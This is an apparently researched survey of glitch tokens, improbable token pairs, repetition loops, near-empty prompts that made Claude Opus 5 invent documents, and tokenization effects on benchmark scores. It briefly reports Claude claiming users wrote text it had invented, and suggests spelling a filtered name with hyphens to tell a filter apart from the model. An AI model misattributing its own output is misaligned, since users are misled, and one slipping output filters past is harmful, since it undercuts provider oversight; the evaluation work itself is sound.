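*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared spam tokens with normal ones. Six experts labelled the tokens of more than two Chinese characters in the vocabulary that GPT-4o and later OpenAI models use. They classed 773 of them (46.6%) as "polluted", including 459 about online gambling and 219 about adult content. The label describes what a phrase is about or whether it is useful, so a polluted token is not necessarily under-trained.

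Zhang, Wang and colleagues then asked ten OpenAI models to explain and repeat both kinds of token. They used DeepSeek-V3 to grade the explanations, and counted a repetition as correct only if it matched the token exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Explain, normal | Explain, polluted | Repeat, normal | Repeat, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
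| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a useful control because its older tokenizer has none of the polluted tokens and splits the same phrases into smaller pieces. It repeated all of the phrases correctly, so they are not inherently hard to copy. It was 13.9 points worse at explaining them than at explaining normal tokens, presumably because some are obscure. GPT-4o's gap was 44.3 points. If obscurity also explains 13.9 points of that gap, the other 30 or so come from the tokens or other differences between the models.

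Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the phrases were common in the initial training text but rare in later training. They give the example of a Chinese news page in mC4, a public collection of web text, where a gambling phrase appears 67 times at the beginning and end. Such repetition would explain why the phrases became tokens and why GPT models often answer one polluted token with another.

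They also estimated how much text in GPT-4o's training data was related to one token, the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress. BPE generally gives common tokens lower numbers, so they fitted the relationship between number and frequency on public text and used it to infer the frequency of this token, number 185,946. After adjusting for how little of a typical page the name takes up, they estimated that about 0.5% of the Chinese training text came from related pages. When they mixed such pages into a public dataset at that rate and built a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497, close to its number in OpenAI's vocabulary.

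This is at best an estimate of the text used to build the tokenizer, which OpenAI may have filtered before training the model. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) gives the same warning about vocabularies in general. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested their method on mC4, it estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while the measured share was 2.14%. They also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common word for "hello". But the two tokens have similar numbers, so the method should give them similar frequencies. Most of the difference probably comes from weighting tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

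### How many repeats are enough

The DeepSeek survey tried each token twice, the GPT-5 test four times and Waligóra's confirmation step ten times. To decide how many tries are enough, suppose that some tokens fail on 5% of requests and others on 50%. If a token fails with probability p and the requests are independent, the chance of exactly j failures in n requests is

P(j) = C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

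where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j requests fail. The evaluator chooses a threshold k and treats the token as a frequent failure if at least k requests fail.

| Requests | Threshold | 5% token wrongly flagged | 50% token missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| 11 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 17 | 4 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Eleven requests are the fewest that keep both error rates below 5%, and seventeen are the fewest that keep both below 1%. With eleven requests, the rule misses a token that fails half the time if the token fails at most twice, which has a probability of (1 + 11 + 55)/2048, or 3.3%.

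The threshold for calling a token anomalous matters as much as the number of requests. Waligóra set it at one or more wrong answers in ten, so a token that fails only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of being flagged. For a large vocabulary, it takes fewer requests to test every token once or twice and save the seventeen requests for suspects, although the first pass will miss some anomalous tokens.

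Each request should start a new conversation, because an earlier wrong answer can influence a later one. The evaluator should also raise the temperature or vary the wording, because repeats at temperature 0 add little information.

### Failures that have another cause

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot would not write the name "David Mayer". It replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*). The cause was outside the model, although one reader in the discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* suspected a glitch token. OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", according to ZME Science. A report in the AI Incident Database attributes this and similar failures to a hard-coded filter that stops the output before it reaches the user.

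An error message doesn't prove that a filter caused the failure, since some of Waligóra's glitch tokens also caused API errors or empty results. A better check is to send the same request through the API, where Willison (2024) noted that the blocked names caused no problems. The evaluator can also ask the model to write the name with hyphens between the letters. A filter that searches for the exact name would let the hyphenated version through, and the model's answer would show that it had read the name correctly.

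A provider may also change a model or filter without announcing it, which may be why ChatGPT's original glitch tokens largely stopped causing failures in February 2023. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI "quietly fixed" the "David Mayer" error but that several other names still triggered it. An evaluator who can't reproduce a failure therefore needs to know whether the system has changed.

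To find out why a glitch token has started to work, the evaluator should rerun a fixed set of strings in every session and save the date, model version, exact prompt and full reply. The set should include publicised glitch tokens, unpublicised ones and normal strings. If only the publicised tokens start to work, the provider has probably patched those strings. If all the glitch tokens start to work, a new model or tokenizer is more likely. If the provider keeps a version of the model unchanged, the evaluator can run the same strings on it for a direct comparison.

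Two accounts can get different results on the same day if a chat service routes their requests to different models. The simplest check is to choose a specific model through the API. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can alternate requests between the accounts and include tokens known to distinguish the models. Several such tokens would be more reliable than one. In the September 2025 test, GPT-5 correctly translated "平台总代理" ("platform general agent") all four times, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano never did.

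Hidden system prompts, instructions a provider adds before a user's message, can also change the reply. Stokel-Walker, in *How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT*, quotes a leaked prompt that told ChatGPT to match the user's tone. Such an instruction could make the model comment on a strange string instead of copying it. The evaluator should repeat the test through the API with a neutral system prompt and include matched normal strings. If the strange string is a glitch token, the model should still fail to copy it but copy the normal strings correctly.

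### The glitch-token probe in garak

garak, an open-source program that scans language models for vulnerabilities, includes a test for glitch tokens. The full version has about 140 fixed strings and six English requests to repeat them, which makes roughly 840 prompts. A faster version uses 100 of the strings. Both are off by default, so a standard garak scan doesn't include the test.

The strings, which include " SolidGoldMagikarp", " petertodd" and 24 invisible control characters, come from the original work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The test therefore suits models that use GPT-2's tokenizer. A newer tokenizer may split " SolidGoldMagikarp" into common pieces, and then a pass shows only that the model can copy an unusual string. The test doesn't cover that model's own under-trained tokens, such as the Chinese spam phrases in GPT-5's vocabulary.

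garak records a failure when the expected string is missing from the reply. A refusal that doesn't quote the string therefore counts as a failure, and a reply that contains the string but explains it wrongly counts as a pass.

Garak's separate "RepeatedToken" test checks whether repeating a string many times makes a model leak data. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that gpt-oss-20b passed 254 of 256 attempts on it, but this score doesn't measure whether the model can read rare tokens. To use garak's glitch test on a current model, an evaluator should replace that test's list of strings with candidates from the model's tokenizer and add normal strings as controls.

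## Failures on strings whose tokens are all well trained

A model can handle every token in its vocabulary and still fail on text made from those tokens. A vocabulary audit checks tokens one at a time to find rare ones, so it can't find a rare sequence of common tokens or a common string in a rare context.

Extending the audit to every sequence isn't practical. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, which gives about 16.4 billion ordered pairs. Testing each pair with one prompt would take 52 years at ten prompts a second, and pairs are only the shortest sequences. There is no list of possible contexts to test. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of where such failures are likely.

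### Pairs of tokens that share a character

*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies partial-byte tokens, which begin or end in the middle of a character. For example, the Japanese character ミ consists of the bytes 0xE3, 0x83 and 0x9F. In one of the paper's examples, one token contains サー followed by the first two of these bytes, and another contains 0x9F followed by 能. Together they form the valid text サーミ能, with the token boundary inside ミ.

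Jang and colleagues built such pairs by joining tokens that end with an unfinished character to tokens that begin with the missing bytes. They kept a pair only if the result was valid text and the tokenizer split it back into the same two tokens, so a user could produce the pair by typing. This left about 71,000 pairs from 1,224 partial-byte tokens in Llama 3.1, and about 1.48 million from 2,956 tokens in Command R. For the experiments, they chose pairs that mix writing systems because they assumed such text hardly ever occurs in training.

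Land and Bartolo report that many partial-byte tokens are under-trained, often because they are leftover fragments, as " TheNitrome" is. To rule out under-training as the cause, Jang and colleagues ranked each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the half that looked less trained. They also built a comparison pair for each improbable pair by replacing both tokens with complete tokens ranked almost the same.

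They then put each phrase into four prompts. One asked the model to repeat the phrase, two asked what it meant, and one used it as a username. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model reproduced it correctly in none of the four. They repeated the experiment with the same text split at character boundaries, so that サーミ能 became サー, ミ and 能. The table shows the failure rates for 71 pairs in Mistral Nemo and 100 in each of the other models.

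| Model | Improbable pairs | Same text, split at character boundaries | Comparison pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 5% | 0% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 50% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 55% | 8% |

The comparison pairs alone would be weak evidence, because they didn't have to mix writing systems and may have been easier to read. The re-split text is a much better control, because the characters are identical. Re-splitting also makes the task harder, because the model has to reproduce more tokens, in a split the tokenizer would never produce, although *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models mostly tolerate unusual splits. The large drops in failures for Llama and Mistral Nemo are therefore strong evidence that the partial-byte tokens caused most of those failures. Exaone still failed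 on half of the phrases after re-splitting, so many of its failures must have another cause.

Command R did slightly worse after re-splitting. All of its pairs contained Hebrew characters, and 81 combined Hebrew with Korean. To test whether this combination was responsible, Jang and colleagues tried 38 Hebrew and Korean pairs in Llama 3.1, where re-splitting reduced the failures from 32 to 20. They concluded that the combination doesn't explain Command R's result. This conclusion seems premature, because Llama still failed on 53% of the re-split pairs, about ten times its rate on other re-split phrases. Under-training may explain part of this, since Llama has no Hebrew tokens in the better-trained half of its vocabulary, but the test doesn't rule out that Hebrew and Korean text is hard in itself.

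Jang and colleagues suggest that a partial-byte token depends too much on its neighbours. The byte 0x9F can end the Japanese ミ, the German ß or the Russian П, so the model needs the preceding token to identify the character. The token made of 0x9F and 能 probably exists because of 功能, a common Chinese word for "function", whose first character also ends in 0x9F. If so, this token appeared many times in training, but nearly always after the same two bytes. An indicator based on row length or direction would classify it as well trained, because it reflects how much training a token received, not how varied its neighbours were.

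This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. A researcher with access to a model's training text could count how many different tokens came before each partial-byte token, then check whether tokens with fewer distinct predecessors fail more often. It would also help to measure how rare the pairs are. Mixed writing systems are only a rough guide to rarity, since ordinary Japanese routinely mixes characters like ミ and 能.

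The usual audit excludes partial-byte tokens, so these pairs need a separate test, and there are few enough to test them all. At four prompts per pair and ten prompts a second, Llama 3.1 would need 284,000 prompts, which would take about eight hours, and Command R would need about a week. The test is most useful for a model that will copy names or database values in several writing systems, where a single changed character can corrupt a record.

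### Long runs of one token

A sequence can also be rare because it repeats a single common token hundreds of times. When users asked older chat models to repeat a word, the models often did so for a while and then drifted into unrelated text. In one LLaMA 1 example, a run of "poem" turned into "poetry", "rhymes" and then a long run of "rhyming". In another, the same word repeated led to a passage about the United States in the 19th century.

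In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this to how a model recognises the start of a text. Many models give the first token far more attention than its content warrants. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it seems to give the model a harmless place to put attention it doesn't need elsewhere.

To create the sink, the model has to identify the first token. In Llama 2, heads in the first attention layer do this by making each token attend mainly to tokens other than itself. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which marks it as first. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this mark by making the token's vector very long, which draws heavy attention in later layers.

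This method breaks down on a long run of identical tokens. Suppose that ten ordinary tokens come before the run, and that a head gives each of them 20 times as much weight as each copy in the run. After n copies, the ordinary tokens receive this share of the attention:

share = (10 × 20) / (10 × 20 + n) = 200 / (200 + n)

The share of attention on tokens other than the copies is 95% after 10 copies, 50% after 200, 17% after 1,000 and 5% after 4,000. The rest goes to the copies, which all carry the same content, so averaging a thousand of them gives the same result as taking one. The last copy's vector is therefore almost the same as if it were the only token in the text, and the model marks it as a first token. These weights are invented, but Yona and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in the limit for models that use standard position encodings.

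Producing a false sink took 450 copies in LLaMA 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Switching off the responsible neurons shrank the abnormal vector lengths of both the first token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the same neurons produce both. The evidence that these neurons also cause the drifting output is less complete, although holding a neuron at its ordinary value kept LLaMA 1 repeating the word in the paper's examples.

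The explanation is incomplete even for Llama 2, because runs of "Another", "bit" and "dust" produced no false sink and Yona and colleagues could not say why. The other models have similar neurons, but their first layers behave differently. All four models are old, so the numbers of copies shouldn't be applied to current models.

Improbable pairs and long runs probably need different remedies. Training on more improbable pairs might teach a model to read them. Training on more long runs might let a model cope with more copies, but Yona and colleagues regard the underlying weakness as inherent in models whose tokens can attend only to earlier ones. An evaluator should therefore lengthen the run until the model fails, and try several tokens, since one that causes no trouble may not be typical.

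### Almost empty messages to Claude Opus 5

In late July 2026, users found that Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5 could respond to an almost empty message with a long invented text. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) traces the discovery to posts on X on 27 July about a divider made of dashes. Two days later, another post spread a version with the words "see the below" and a long dash. Claude sometimes gave the expected reply, that nothing was attached, but at other times it wrote stories, letters or messages that looked as if a user had written them. Some responses contained a whole invented conversation, with both user and assistant turns.

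The only systematic measurements come from a hobby blog, Austin’s Nerdy Things (2026), in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*. The blogger reports 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock and 720 through Anthropic's API. No outside researcher reviewed the study, and Claude Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis. A critique by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to two findings being dropped. The blogger published the raw responses, so anyone can check the counts.

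One part of the study compared short messages by the average length of the reply.

| Message | Mean output tokens |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| `----------` | 1,399 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `___` | 666 |
| `===` | 464 |
| `***` | 254 |
| `<hr>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` and two similar strings | 84 to 223 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `-` | 91 |
| `hi` | 34 |

These averages come from 72 calls over 15 messages, or about five calls per message, which is very few when the replies vary so much. In ten identical calls with three dashes, the shortest reply had 17 tokens and the longest had 4,867. One reply of that length among five would add more than 970 tokens to the average, so the order of the messages in the table means little. The contrast between two dashes and three is more believable, because three dashes also produced invented documents in most cases in separate runs on Anthropic's API.

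Austin's Nerdy Things concludes that the trigger is the grammar of Markdown, a simple text-formatting system in which three dashes make a horizontal line and two dashes make nothing. The study's own results don't fit this rule well. In Markdown, `1.` starts a numbered list, `>` starts a quotation and a single dash starts a bulleted list, but none of these had much effect. The string `===` has no function on its own, but it led to longer replies. The results better fit a looser explanation, that the strongest triggers are strings that often open or divide a document, so a model trained on many documents would predict more text after them.

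Another experiment supports the idea that Claude was continuing the user's text. The blogger sent the opening of a web page's settings block, three dashes followed by the line "layout: post". Some replies began with "_id" or "_title", which turned the user's last word into "post_id" or "post_title". These replies are hard to explain as stray text from Anthropic's software, because they depended on the exact word at the end of the message. Claude didn't continue ordinary prose cut off mid-word, "The quick brown fo". In all 12 attempts, it pointed out that the message was incomplete.

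The system prompt made a large difference. The following results are for three dashes sent through Anthropic's API.

| System prompt | Replies that were invented documents |
|---|---|
| None | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 9 of 12 |
| The same, with thinking turned on | 1 of 12 |
| One line saying that Claude is chatting with a user | 0 of 24 |

Turning on thinking without a system prompt didn't help, and the model invented a document in 10 of 12 replies. The true rate behind the result of 0 in 24 could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence, but the result suggests that most chat products would rarely show the problem, since they normally tell the model that it is talking to a user.

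Refusals also complicate the counts, so they need to be counted separately here too. Of the 720 calls through Anthropic's API, 10.7% ended in a refusal, and the software sometimes withheld text that the model had already written. All 12 attempts with the unfinished title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" ended in a refusal. Removing the number reduced the refusals to 0 of 12, and changing "Maintenance" to "Survey" reduced them to 1 of 12. The blogger had no explanation for this.

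### Replications and explanations

Other users reproduced the behaviour, but not reliably. In the comments on Hruss (2026), *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one user reports success in about 70% of attempts after changing the type of dash. Another failed more than 30 times in Anthropic's chat app, then succeeded through the API. A third compared accounts on the same subscription and concluded that some couldn't show the behaviour at all, perhaps because Anthropic routed their requests differently. These reports are uncontrolled but consistent with the blog study's finding that the surrounding set-up matters a great deal.

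The behaviour also occurred in Claude Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5. After 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 but still could in Opus 4.8. Nicholls suspects that Anthropic fixed the newer model, but notes that the company had made no public comment, so outsiders can only infer the cause.

Nicholls considers it very unlikely that Claude was leaking other people's messages, as some users thought, partly because the supposed user messages were full of phrases typical of Claude. Many also used details from Nicholls's own saved memory, a summary of earlier chats that the app adds to the conversation. One reply was a rejection letter from a medical journal for a study that Nicholls had never done. Another person's conversation could not have supplied those details.

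Hruss and Nicholls both think that Claude was acting more like a base model, a model that has learned to continue text but not yet to answer messages. Developers train a chat model first on large amounts of text and then on conversations. A message containing only a divider would be rare in those conversations, although dividers are very common in documents.

Some invented numbers show how this could produce the pattern in the blog study. Suppose a document is 1,000 times as likely to start with three dashes as a chat message is to consist only of them. Suppose also the chat format makes a conversation 500 times as likely as a document. The odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of a document, a probability of 67%. If a system prompt makes a conversation another 100 times as likely, the probability of a document falls to 2%. For a message that is common in chats, such as "hi", the chat format alone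 is enough to make a conversation more likely. A model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training to predict text should push it towards similar results.

The outputs kept Claude's style and sometimes turned into normal answers, so they weren't exactly those of a base model. When users asked about an invented text, Claude usually claimed the user had written it. Claude seems to have lost track of where the user's turn ended, rather than lost its later training altogether.

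In *Regression*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer writes that GPT-5.5 often gave two nearly identical answers to the opening message of a conversation in one reply. The charges for output tokens confirmed that the model had generated both. This problem may be related to the Claude case, because an opening message also has little context around it, but opening messages are common, so the resemblance may be superficial.

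### The GPT-6 report and other repetition loops

Tang and colleagues list GPT-6 among the current models that have glitch tokens. Their source is a 2026 bug report on OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". They don't name a string that triggers the loop, and GPT-6 isn't one of the ten models they tested. The title describes only a repetition loop, and the DeepSeek survey found that such loops can occur without a glitch token in the input.

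Users have reported similar loops in many other models:

- In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "are" about 1,000 times while planning a programming task. A reply in the thread calls this a known issue that had also affected DeepSeek and Codex.
- In *Gemini 2.5 Pro enters infinite "\b" repetition loop (65k+ tokens billed)* (2026), Google's model repeated an invisible backspace character until it reached its limit of about 65,000 output tokens.
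- In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking*, the model repeated an exclamation mark until it had filled its 256,000-token context.

The words and characters in these loops include "are" and "!", which no one would expect to be under-trained. The reports also don't identify an unusual string in the input. Yona and colleagues studied models that stopped repeating a word when they should have continued, so their explanation doesn't account for a model that continues when it should stop.

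Claude Opus 5 also produced a repetition loop in the blog study. After an almost empty message, it drafted a suitable two-sentence reply within about 1,500 characters. It then wrote "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times, among other short lines, before giving the same reply about 4,000 characters later. The rare context may have started the loop, but a single example can't establish that.

An evaluator can test whether a particular string causes a loop by comparing it with matched normal strings in the same prompt. For the GPT-6 report, someone would first have to identify a candidate string.

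### Whether "glitch token" fits these cases

Whether these failures count as glitch tokens depends partly on the definition. Raemon and CronoDAS's phrase "cause anomalous output" could cover a divider that makes Claude write a short story. The user's experience is also much the same, since a harmless string leads to a bizarre reply. But Tang and colleagues define glitch tokens as "anomalous vocabulary entries", and the Claude and GPT-6 cases don't meet that definition on the available evidence. The third report they cite, on GPT-5, does meet it, because that model failed to repeat or translate particular entries in its vocabulary.

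The best argument against calling three dashes a glitch token in Claude is the effect of the system prompt. A defective embedding for the divider would enter the model whenever the divider appeared, whatever the system prompt said. Yet one line in the system prompt about a conversation with a user reduced the invented documents to 0 of 24. "See the below" is even less likely to be a glitch token, since it consists of three very common words. A direct test would be to ask Claude to copy a line of three dashes from the middle of an ordinary message. None of these reports includes that test, but Claude would probably pass it.

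Improbable pairs are harder to classify, because the fault involves particular vocabulary entries, but each entry works with its usual neighbours. Calling either one a glitch token would lead an evaluator to look for a badly trained row when there isn't one, so "glitch sequence" would be a more accurate name for the pair.

The cause of a failure matters more than its name, and a few changes to the failing prompt usually narrow down the cause. The table gives the expected result of each change.

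| Change to the prompt | Rare token | Improbable pair | Rare context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the same token or tokens among their usual neighbours | Still fails | Passes | Passes |
| Put the whole string in an ordinary request to copy it | Still fails | Still fails | Passes |
| Re-split the string | Often passes | Usually passes | Probably still fails |
| Describe the conversation in a system prompt | Still fails | Still fails | May pass |

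The entries for re-splitting in a rare context and for system prompts with rare tokens or improbable pairs are predictions from the explanations above, not measured results. The other entries have exceptions, such as Command R, which did not improve after re-splitting. A long run of one token must be tested separately, by shortening it and seeing whether the failure disappears.

Evaluators can't list every rare context, but almost empty messages are an easy place to start. A reasonable set would include an empty message, several kinds of divider, a heading with no text below it, a reference to a missing attachment and a document cut off after its first line. Evaluators should run each one with no system prompt, with a minimal one and with the one the finished product will use. Identical calls can produce very different replies, so a few attempts aren't enough. If the model invents a document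 in 10% of its replies to a message, it takes 29 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

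## What rare tokens and unusual splits do to capability scores

Tang and colleagues report seemingly conflicting results for a repair that replaces each glitch token in a model's input with a different split of the same text. The repair raised the average accuracy of five models from 45.2% to 67.8% on tasks built around glitch tokens, but it changed no model's average score on four standard benchmarks by more than 0.025 percentage points.

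### Tasks built around glitch tokens

For each of the five models, the evaluation used 2,000 tokens drawn at random from that model's list of glitch tokens, and each token appeared in three tasks. The entity task asked about something whose name contained the token, and GPT-5.6-Terra judged whether the answer was relevant. The copying task asked for an exact repetition of a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens. In the code task, the token was the name of a variable or function, which the model had to use correctly to complete the code. The table gives the average accuracy, with the lowest and highest models' scores in brackets.

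| Task | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Entity questions | 43.7% (36.4–46.5) | 69.3% (61.6–73.6) |
| Exact copying | 39.5% (33.3–45.2) | 65.7% (59.0–74.1) |
| Code identifiers | 52.6% (45.6–56.3) | 68.3% (61.0–72.2) |

The 22.6-point gain is better evidence about the tokens than the starting score of 45.2%, because the text and questions stayed the same. The tasks had no version with ordinary names, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures are related to the tokens. The gain probably understates the effect on the tokens that the repair changed, since the repair had replacements for only 78% to 90% of the sample.

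Some of the sampled tokens also seem to be harmless. The models passed all three tasks on 29.3% of the tokens. If failures on the three tasks were independent, that figure would be only about 9% (0.437 × 0.395 × 0.526). The failures are therefore concentrated on particular tokens, which is expected because the list includes tokens for which the only error was a wrong character count.

### Why the average hardly moves

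The standard benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (exam questions), ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Tang and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of the first three and all 164 HumanEval tasks, and weighted the four benchmarks equally. The largest change in any of the ten models they tested was one question out of 1,000, which is 0.1/4 = 0.025 points of the combined score.

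The simplest way to reconcile this with the gain of 22.6 points is dilution:

change in average = share of items affected × points lost on each

Suppose 0.1% of benchmark items contain a glitch token and the model loses 22.6 points on them. The average then falls by 0.001 × 22.6, or about 0.02 points, roughly the size of the changes observed.

The measured share is much higher than the assumed 0.1%. Across the ten models, 1.9% of the items contained a glitch token, and the repair changed the input for 1.5% of all items (489 of 31,640). If the models had lost 22.6 points on those 489 items, the repair would have raised the average by about 0.35 points, 14 times the largest change in any model. It changed the result on only seven of them, improving five and worsening two.

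So there must be a second kind of dilution. Most questions that contain a glitch token can be answered without reading it, just as an arithmetic problem has the same answer whatever the shopkeeper is called. In another test that supports this, Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into sentences and asked three models about the ordinary words nearby. The models answered 89.4% of the questions correctly without any repair.

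The seven changes also give a rough estimate of how many items depended on the token. At a gain of 22.6 points, about 13 such items would produce the observed net gain of three correct answers. That is 0.04% of the 31,640 items, so the assumed 0.1% is about the right size if it refers to items whose answer depends on a glitch token. Because the estimate rests on only seven changes, it could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

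In practice, evaluators wouldn't notice a change this small. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or 1.3 points, which is 50 times the largest change the repair made. Two models could have the same benchmark average even if only one of them misreads thousands of names. To find the problem, an evaluator has to separately score items that contain suspect tokens, and choose items that can't be answered without reading those tokens.

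### Ordinary text in an unusual split

How a tokenizer splits ordinary text can also affect a score. The tokenizer produces one split for any text, called the canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. For example, " cat" could enter a model as one token, as " c" and "at", or as single characters.

*Broken Tokens?* tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, using the canonical split, random finer splits and a character-by-character split. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept, on average.

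| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These are good results for input that the models had practically never seen in training, but on multiple-choice tests the percentages overstate how well the models did. OLMo 2's score on ARC-Challenge fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random splits, so it kept 51% of its score. But guessing among four options gives 25%, and OLMo 2's margin over guessing fell from 52.0 to 14.6 points, so it kept only 28% of that margin.

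On some tasks, Llama 3.1 8B did better with an unusual split. Splitting text into single characters raised its score on counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and on choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%. The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, gives 1, 000 and 000, which keeps the thousands and millions aligned. Grouping from the right raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%, so an evaluator who saw only the first score would have underestimated the model's ability at this arithmetic.

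How much damage is visible also depends on the type of benchmark. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) tested Qwen2 7B with tokenizers that had the usual vocabulary but didn't apply the merges in the order BPE had learned them. One ignored the merges and worked from left to right, always taking the longest vocabulary entry that matched the text. The table shows some of the results. COMET and BLEU both score translations against a reference. COMET uses a trained model to judge meaning, while BLEU counts matching word sequences. MAUVE measures how closely generated texts resemble human writing, with 1 as the best score.

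| Split | ARC | MMLU | Czech to English, COMET | Czech to English, BLEU | Open-ended writing, MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 86.9% | 65.6% | 0.685 | 18.4 | 0.904 |
| Longest entry first | 90.3% | 70.5% | 0.633 | 12.8 | 0.985 |
| Single characters | 86.0% | 62.4% | 0.520 | 5.2 | 0.399 |
| Merges in random order | 85.3% | 61.7% | 0.633 | 3.5 | 0.245 |

Applying the merges in random order lowered the ARC score by only 1.6 points but ruined the model's open-ended writing. A multiple-choice answer is only a letter or a few words, so the test can miss a fault that becomes obvious over several sentences. The choice of metric also matters. In Czech translation, random order scored as well as the longest-entry method on COMET but far worse on BLEU. The longest-entry method's gains are surprising and come from a single model, so they need replication before anyone relies on them.

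Sawada and Goyal also looked for a link between sensitivity to token splits and under-trained tokens. Among 2,998 German sentences for translation, they compared "sensitive" ones, where a small change in the split changed the result a lot, with "robust" ones, where a large change had little effect. For each sentence, they found the token with the shortest embedding. The length of that embedding averaged about 1,540 to 1,630 in the sensitive group and 2,720 to 2,890 in the robust group, on the paper's own scale. This fits the idea that a few poorly trained tokens cause much of the harm. But it is only a correlation, and sentence length could distort it, because a longer sentence has more chances to contain a short embedding.

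### Differences between languages

The benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?* were in English, which is a favourable case. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models on six tasks in 27 languages. Relative to the canonical split, random splits lowered the average score by 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B, 11.4% for Qwen3 8B and 23.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's average fell by about 15 percentage points from 63.9%.

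Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on ARC questions, so their results are roughly comparable. Scores fell by a relative 18.5% in English and by an average of 24.3% in the multilingual version. The studies used different prompts and chose random splits differently, so language may not explain the whole gap. But Ghosh and Jyothi found large differences between languages using the same method. English scores held up well even with finer splits, while German, French and Portuguese scores fell substantially in Llama. In Gemma, the worst-affected languages included Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque.

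Re-splitting lowered scores more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. The pattern was similar across individual English questions. Ghosh and Jyothi fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a model answers an ARC question correctly after re-splitting, given its result with the canonical split and the average number of tokens per word. The coefficient for tokens per word was −1.11, so one extra token per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^−1.11, or about 0.33, although that is a big difference in tokens per word for English.

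Longer input can't be the main cause of the drop. Most of the drop remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits whose length was within 5% of the canonical split's. The position of the token boundaries must itself matter.

The main analysis leaves out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Armenian, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Re-splitting can hardly divide such text any further, so a small drop in score would not mean that the model reads it well. The canonical split may itself hurt performance in these languages, and the test would miss this because it measures only the drop from the canonical split's score.

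Before comparing splits, it also helps to check that the score with the canonical split is well above chance. Qwen3 4B scored 25.9% on a multilingual exam with the canonical split, and its score was about 27% higher in relative terms with random splits. Ghosh and Jyothi treat this improvement as arbitrary because the model often failed to follow the instructions in the first place.

### Spaces in code and at the end of a prompt

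Ordinary formatting can change how text is split into tokens, without any special access to the model. In one example from *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), adding a space after the dot in ".factorial" changes the tokens from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and " factorial". The program does the same thing either way, but a model translated it into another programming language incorrectly without the space and correctly with it.

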